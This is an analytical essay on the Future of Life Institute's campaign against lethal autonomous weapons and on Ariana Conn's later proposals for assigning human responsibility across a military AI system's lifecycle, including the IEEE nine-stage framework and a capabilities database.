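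Scharre disagreed with FLI about how governments and armed groups would behave, but he thought the two sides differed little on engineering. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018), he described recent attacks on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and on an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted larger and more autonomous attacks, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

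Later events have partly supported both sides. Russia and Ukraine have built millions of small attack drones, so governments were willing to mass-produce cheap flying weapons. But people fly most of these drones, the two countries have used them mainly on the battlefield, and terrorists have not carried out massacres like those in the film.

The film is also in tension with Conn's 2016 complaint about articles that stoke fear of AI, since FLI was now frightening people on purpose. She could fairly answer that the film is about people misusing simple machines, a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence, but viewers may not have noticed that distinction.

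### The pledge and its press release

After the 2015 letter asked governments to act, signatories of the 2018 pledge made a commitment of their own. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reports that they agreed a machine should never decide to take a human life. Because strong laws did not exist, they pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of LAWS. FLI hoped this would also push governments toward a treaty.

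Tegmark announced the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm, with Walsh as another main organizer. At launch, over 160 companies and organizations in 36 countries and 2,400 individuals in 90 countries had signed it. Conn's name is on the press release and on *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the page that explained the pledge to possible signatories. The comments collected on that page include a good reply to people who imagine precise strikes on "bad guys". One signatory wrote that weapons eventually reach rogue actors, who may turn out to include the people who paid for the weapons.

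Three claims in Conn's press release need correcting. One is that AI leaders had taken concrete action "for the first time". Meyer reported that dozens of AI and robotics experts had boycotted the South Korean university KAIST earlier that year over its work with a defense firm, and that KAIST had promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

Conn also wrote in the press release that 26 countries supported "some type of ban, including China". The wording is defensible but misleading. On the podcast, which came out two weeks later, Walsh and Wareham both explained that China wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons, which would leave it free to develop and produce them. Conn knew by then that China's position was "complicated" and asked Wareham about it. Wareham's campaign put an asterisk beside China on its list, but Meyer's article in Fortune simply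 listed China among the countries that had endorsed the ban.

Finally, Conn cited space weapons as a class that states had already banned, and repeated this to Scharre. Scharre's own list of successful bans included nuclear weapons in orbit and weapons of any kind on the moon, but not conventional weapons in orbit. A month later at the UN, FLI's speaker correctly referred to "space-based nuclear weapons".

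### Two statements in Geneva

FLI addressed the CCW meetings in August 2018 and March 2019. Neither published text names the speaker, so there is no good basis for crediting Conn with either speech. Kirsten Gronlund's byline is on the page for the second, but that doesn't show she delivered it.

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018) consisted mostly of the 2015 letter, read aloud on behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers. It also included an appeal from 137 heads of AI and robotics companies, the latest figures for the pledge, and an offer of technical help with definitions. Its purpose was to present the profession's opposition to diplomats, and it contained almost no new argument.

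The second speech, *2019 Statement to the United Nations in Support of a Ban* (Gronlund, 2019), had more substance. The speaker told delegates that researchers at Auburn University had fooled image recognition software by tipping a school bus or fire truck on its side, which matters because battlefields are full of overturned vehicles. To illustrate human failings, the speaker described a Georgia Tech experiment in which a fire alarm went off while students were alone in a room with a clearly marked exit. Almost all of them followed a robot that led them away from the exit, even when someone had warned them that the robot was unreliable.

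This evidence raises a problem for the definition in Conn's press release, which depends on whether a person makes the final decision. If people under pressure follow machines as readily as those students did, a person could formally make that decision while the software effectively chose the target. The speaker seemed to recognize this, and asked for a treaty under which algorithms could neither make the decision to kill nor "unduly influence" it. Such a treaty would cover many more systems than the pledge does. After leaving FLI, Conn went further and argued against treating autonomous weapons as a single class.

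### What followed

The campaign was good at getting attention. Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, listed coverage of the pledge by CNN, the Guardian, NPR, Forbes, the Washington Post and Newsweek. Over 220 organizations and 2,800 individuals had signed it by the end of July, and FLI told the March 2019 meeting that nearly 4,000 people had signed. But Scharre told Conn that when he explained the pledge to someone in the break room at CNN, he had to say that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots. He thought it didn't sound like a near-term problem to many people.

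It is harder to show that the pledge changed what anyone built. Most signatories had no plans to make weapons, and FLI had no way to check on those who might. Google DeepMind signed, but Google as a whole did not. The clearest change in a company's conduct that year came from staff pressure at Google. More than 4,000 employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Google then agreed not to renew the contract and, some weeks before the pledge, published its own promise not to design AI for weapons.

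In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop weapons from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a signatory of FLI's pledge, co-wrote the post announcing the change. This did not break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment once its interests change, which is a good argument for the binding law FLI wanted.

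The CCW has not produced that law. The August 2018 meeting reached no conclusions, although Wareham had hoped that states could agree to negotiate by the end of that year and finish a treaty in the next. The prospects looked better eight years later. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, ahead of a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a Peruvian ambassador drafted a plan for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. During the conference, the campaigners counted 98 countries in favor of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

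The conference ended on November 21 without a decision to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the text provided only for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome, with a target date of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

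Scharre's doubts from 2018 have held up. Humanitarian arguments persuaded many governments, but not the military powers whose agreement the CCW requires. FLI's campaign can't fairly be blamed for this, since the consensus rule lets any one country veto a decision. FLI can't take much credit for the 98 countries either, because Human Rights Watch and its partners had been lobbying governments since 2013. Its particular contribution was to get thousands of AI researchers on record. Docherty cited them in August 2018 as evidence of the "public conscience" that the Martens Clause protects.

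Løvold now wants supporters to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. They could probably get one, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join. Docherty believes that a treaty can stigmatize the weapon and so restrain countries that never sign it. Scharre's history gives her some support, since he found that armies have sometimes held back without a written agreement and sometimes broken treaties they had signed.

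## Keeping humans responsible for autonomous weapons: Conn's work after FLI

Since leaving FLI, Conn has founded Mag10 Consulting, which helps researchers and nonprofits with ethical and policy questions. She also leads a research group on autonomy and AI in defense systems at the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards. According to HCSS, the think tank in The Hague, she helped found Global Shield, a nonprofit that works with governments to reduce global catastrophic risk.

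Her latest dated biography, from November 2025, describes her as an instructor in computing ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, the president of Mag10, and an expert adviser to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. A biography from May 2025 describes her as leading the IEEE group. An undated profile on the GESDA Radar site lists her as cofounder and president of TANGO Futures, so it is unclear when she took up that post or whether she still holds it. There is also no sign that she still holds a post at Global Shield. The GESDA profile credits her with public statements on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but it gives no dates, so it doesn't establish whether she delivered either of FLI's speeches in Geneva.

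### Control before the moment of use

Conn gives the simplest account of her recent thinking in one of the three essays in Boyd, Conn and Trabucco's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford published in November 2025. She places weapons on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. A knife is entirely under its user's control. A gun is a little further along, because nobody controls the bullet after it leaves the barrel. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, is "basically an autonomous system". Its sensors can't target people directly, but Conn adds that a growing number of weapons can.

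An autonomous weapon is most autonomous during use, when it may be out of radio contact or one of so many that no soldier could watch them all. Conn concludes that looking for the responsible person only at that point will often be futile. She wants to assign responsibility starting much earlier, when people decide whether to build the weapon and what it should do, because that is when they have the most control.

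Her example of the gun complicates this. Nobody can call back a bullet, but courts have little trouble holding the shooter responsible, because the shooter chose a target and could usually see it just before firing. The designers of a weapon that searches for its own target control different things in advance. They can limit how far it flies and what it looks for, but they can't know who will be standing beside the target when it strikes.

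Conn and Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, make a fuller case in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025). They point out that states wrote the laws of war for weapons that behave predictably. If such a weapon hits the wrong person, the user made a mistake, someone earlier supplied a faulty weapon, or something damaged it, and it should be possible to find out which. Automation was already making this harder before modern AI. At least 89 militaries have air defense systems, which can often detect and fire on targets without further human input. Some of these systems have shot down airliners or hit friendly forces. AI makes weapons even harder to predict because it doesn't process information as people do.

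Conn and Bode also want diplomats to change their wording. The question "What happens if the system misidentifies a target?" makes the machine sound like the one deciding. They would ask instead what happens if a person permits the use of a system that then kills civilians, and who was responsible for the system at each earlier stage. This is a sensible suggestion from a communicator and easy to adopt, though they admit it may not settle how much human control is enough.

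### The IEEE lifecycle framework

The research group that Conn leads published IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* on October 4, 2024. Conn and Bode were co-authors. The framework divides the life of a military system into nine stages, each with decisions that somebody can be responsible for. The descriptions in this table condense a summary in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the main report of the commission that Conn advised.

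| Stage | What people have to decide or establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Why the military needs the system, what it must do, and what limits it should have |
| 2. Research and development | Which data and design to use, and whether the system passes its first tests and legal reviews |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Whether it meets the buyer's needs |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether it does what its makers intended |
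| 5. Education, training and human-system integration | What leaders, commanders and users must learn |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Whether leaders understand how it works and how it could fail |
| 7. Operational command and control | How commanders will decide when to use it, and how to keep it up to date |
| 8. Tactical employment | Whether the unit in the field knows its limits and can monitor it |
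| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Whether to keep it, change it or withdraw it |

The stages can overlap or occur in a different order. Five activities continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, training, testing and maintenance, risk assessment, and the transfer of responsibility and knowledge from one group to the next.

That last activity matters most for Conn's purpose. If testers discover that a drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks in snow, the warning has to reach the people who write the training course, the commander who chooses where to send the drone, and the unit that launches it. Testers who keep the problem to themselves share the blame if the drone destroys an ambulance, but most of the blame falls on a commander who read the warning and launched the drone in a snowstorm anyway.

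Conn and Bode accept that holding operators or even their commander accountable may be unreasonable if nobody trained the operators properly or the system gives them data faster than they can read it. One safeguard they recommend is Human Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 for how ready a technology is for people to use. It matches the scale NASA developed for technical readiness, and the US Defense Department adopted a standard for it in 2025.

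Conn models this on aviation. After a plane crash, she writes, investigators establish whether the user or the equipment failed, then go back through the logs to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) use the same comparison and count an aircraft's designers, regulators, maintainers and pilots as parts of the system.

Civil aviation accident investigation is a good model for finding out what went wrong, but it is less suited to deciding whom to punish. Under international rules, its purpose is to prevent accidents, and investigators don't assign blame, partly because people talk more freely when they aren't incriminating themselves. Conn wants one process to both find the cause and decide who is at fault. Civil investigators can also usually reach the wreckage and publish their findings. After a wartime strike, the wreckage may be in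 enemy territory, and the side that holds the logs may have strong reasons to hide them.

### A database of capabilities

In May 2025, Conn wrote the policy note *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* for GC REAIM with Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, and Catherine Tessier, who studies robot ethics at the French research organization ONERA. The note turns the framework into a more specific proposal.

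Boyd and colleagues begin by arguing that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon. People normally classify weapons by what they deliver (explosives or poison gas), by how they deliver it, or by their purpose, such as shooting down aircraft. Autonomy can be added to almost any of them. Many autonomous functions, such as planning a robot's route, worry hardly anyone. But a program that only recommends targets may fall outside the usual definitions because a human remains in charge, yet still lead to many more civilian deaths. Those definitions also cover weapons that states already accept. Boyd and colleagues give two American examples, the Navy's close-in gun system and the Patriot missile system. Both can engage targets unaided once someone has activated them, and neither contains AI in the modern sense.

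This argument shows persuasively that the usual definitions are broad, but not that states can't regulate autonomous weapons as a group. The treaty against anti-personnel mines defines them by what sets them off, a person's presence or touch, whatever explosive they contain. Conn and her co-authors list landmines among the classes of weapon that states have restricted, and later cite anti-personnel mines as an automated weapon that is ethically problematic without any AI. A treaty could take much the same approach to weapons that select human targets, though some cases would be hard to classify, as with most treaties.

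The three prefer to examine each autonomous capability (a single function such as navigation or target recognition) and record who is responsible for it. They combine the IEEE framework with a "chain of responsibility" model, under which everyone who interacts with a system has a duty to take reasonable care that their own part of the work is safe. After an incident, investigators check the whole chain to find who failed in that duty.

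The records would be in two kinds of database. One would be international and public, with four fields for each capability: what it is, what people might use it for, how programmers build it, and its known risks. The developers of each weapon would also keep a database about that weapon, and most of these would probably be secret. Each would have the same four fields, plus seven more for internal components, external components, design, procurement, testing, training and deployment. Developers would be encouraged to report new capabilities, uses and risks to the public database.

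They use facial recognition as a worked example. The public entry would list the technology's uses, such as finding targets, watching for threats and recognizing friendly soldiers, and explain that it usually relies on machine learning and reference images, some perhaps taken from social media. Under risks, the entry would distinguish between a weapon that fires when it confirms a particular person's identity, a drone that spots a wanted person by chance in a public place, and a system that targets everyone with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. It would also warn that an unchecked mistake could kill the wrong person.

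The second entry covers a hypothetical weapon that targets people by their faces, posture or movements. Its risk field covers dangers that come from combining capabilities. For example, a drone with this software and good navigation might help a state find a terrorist or help a dictator terrorize citizens. The component fields list cameras, radars and microphones inside the system, and cloud storage and networks outside it. At the design stage, the developers must ask whether anyone needs a weapon that targets people instead of facilities. During procurement, a buyer's late changes to the requirements may create new vulnerabilities.

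In the testing field, Conn and her colleagues ask whether the software can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, whether a disguise will fool it, and "What does a recognition rate of 96% mean exactly?" They leave the last question open, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose the system recognizes its target 96% of the time and wrongly flags 4% of everyone else. If it scans 10,000 people, one of whom is the target, it will flag about 400 innocent people and probably the target too. A buyer would be badly wrong to read "96%" as the chance that a flagged person is the target.

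The training field covers whether a supervisor would dare to overrule a confident machine, or would trust it too much. The deployment field raises a harder problem. According to the paper, a person must make the decision before the system recognizes anyone, which assumes that nothing relevant changes in between. In a city, that assumption could fail within seconds.

The entry is very useful as a list of questions, but no answer in it automatically stops a project. A developer could record that the software can't recognize surrender, note this as a risk and carry on. Someone outside the database would have to decide which answers are unacceptable. The authors do call their fields a starting point and ask only that the international community consider the approach.

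### The ban, seven years later

In 2018 Conn campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which she personally supported. In 2025 she and her co-authors wrote that autonomous weapons "cannot be meaningfully considered–or regulated–as a class". By then she was also concerned about software that only advises a human, which FLI's pledge did not cover.

Conn still starts from the principle that only people can be legally responsible for an attack, and she still treats the targeting of people as especially serious. In her remark about the Harpy's sensors, she makes the same distinction as in her 2018 definition.

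In her three 2025 texts, Conn doesn't mention the FLI campaign, explain her change of approach or say whether she still wants a ban. The texts shouldn't be read as a retraction. Her objection to treating autonomous weapons as a class counts against a treaty that bans all of them, but a state could accept it and still prohibit a specific use, such as letting software choose whom to kill by their faces. Conn and Bode suggest that new law may be necessary so that people who made early decisions can be held accountable. That would be regulation, and it doesn't show whether she supports a prohibition. In the Hoover essay, Conn observes that armies and manufacturers kept adding autonomous features while the legal debate went on. That could be a reason to work on something other than a treaty, but she doesn't say it is why she changed her approach.

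### Would anyone actually answer for a mistake?

Spreading responsibility over nine stages could leave hundreds of people slightly responsible and nobody punished. GC REAIM accepts that responsibility for complex systems is shared, but tries to keep individual duties distinct. A state remains responsible for its forces' actions even if software influenced the decision, and operators can still be guilty of war crimes. But a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which an engineer who chose poor training data five years earlier probably didn't have. International law doesn't make companies directly liable either. A commander's duty to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates applies to human subordinates, so the commission warns against extending it to machines.

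This exposes a danger in Conn's approach. If poor training excuses the operator, blame moves to an earlier stage where the law may hold nobody responsible. Conn and Bode see this gap, so they raise the possibility of new law. Until that exists, the framework could help a defense lawyer more than a prosecutor. They reply that careful records at every handover would at least show who knew what, and a government could use them to dismiss an official, compensate a victim or withdraw a weapon without proving a crime. That seems right, and it would improve on an inquiry that stops at the soldier who pressed the button.

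Supporters of a treaty have a more basic objection, which is that the law places duties on commanders for each attack, as Moyes told Conn in 2018, and no design meeting can settle in advance who will be present at an attack. Better paperwork also wouldn't answer the objection about human dignity, which GC REAIM also records. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* adds that commanders remain legally accountable for AI-assisted targeting but can't exercise that responsibility meaningfully when software produces targets faster than anyone can review them.

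The lifecycle approach is best understood as an addition to control at the time of use, since Conn and Bode don't propose to replace the commander's judgment. They write that political and military leaders must stay accountable for using force, and that testers should raise the alarm early if a system seems to turn its users into "button pushers". Conn is less clear in her Hoover essay, where she writes that adequate control may be nearly impossible if one looks only at the time of use. If so, a treaty supporter can fairly answer that nobody should use the weapon. Conn doesn't say what should happen to a system that has excellent records from stages 1 to 7 but no meaningful human judgment at stage 8.

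Secrecy is another problem. The public database would describe facial recognition in general, without revealing which army had put it in which drone. Any incriminating entries would be in the secret databases, which the developers themselves would write. Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military law at the University of Copenhagen whose essay appeared with Conn's in Boyd and colleagues, compares AI with chemical weapons. An international body could count and destroy stocks of poison gas, but algorithms leave few physical traces. She also recalls the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which achieved little without a credible way to check compliance. Several colonial powers claimed it applied only to wars between Europeans.

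Trabucco's argument counts against a ban at least as much as against the database. She thinks AI is "too diffuse to ban outright", and that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Conn's approach has the advantage that a government can start keeping records without waiting for its rivals to agree. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons for legality under Article 36, and their reviewers could demand the secret entries. But those reviewers would work for the government that wanted the weapon. The proposal needs an inspector with a security clearance and some independence, perhaps reporting to a parliament, and the policy note doesn't provide for one.

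Some of Conn's collaborators have since warned about how people might use the lifecycle idea. In June 2026, Dorsey, Assaad, Bode and a fourth author pointed out in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that "lifecycle" has two meanings. To engineers, it is a mostly linear series of stages from planning to retirement. Lawyers and social scientists often mean the continuing interaction between a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it, which doesn't divide neatly into stages. The four argue that governance should start with whether to use a system at all. They fear that a framework without meaningful oversight could become a checklist that makes a harmful project look responsible.

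The IEEE framework partly meets this concern with its five continuing activities. The concern applies more to the database, because people may simply fill in the eleven boxes on its form. To remedy this, Dorsey and her co-authors recommend documentation, including records of test methods, performance limits, human review and lessons from actual use. These records would give investigators evidence, but someone with the power to stop the project would still have to read them.

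### Who has taken up the framework

The clearest sign of adoption is the commission's September 2025 report, which takes the nine IEEE stages as its starting point and recommends national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. Conn was one of three expert advisers whom the commission thanked for sustained help with the text, though the commissioners alone are responsible for its conclusions. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is also organized around the nine stages. It is a guide for policymakers, developers and users, and drew on 49 participants. Bode led the project and Conn was on the research team. Both documents bring the framework to a wider audience, but they are weak evidence that it has persuaded people who didn't help write the framework.

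Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the drone-footage program that Google's employees protested against. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) urged the Defense Department to adopt a framework with nine stages. The stages match the IEEE list almost word for word, although he doesn't name it, so he probably didn't come up with them independently.

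His reasons differ from Conn's. He wants the United States to field autonomous systems, including lethal ones, faster than China and Russia, and thinks a lifecycle approach would help it keep a military advantage. He shares many of her precautions, writing that nobody should use an advanced AI weapon for the first time in combat and that commanders must know whether they can recall one after launch. His support makes it more plausible that an army would accept the framework. It also confirms that someone can follow all nine stages with the aim of building more autonomous weapons, which treaty campaigners would fear.

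The framework is a white paper that no military has to follow, and IEEE lists no active project to turn it into a standard.
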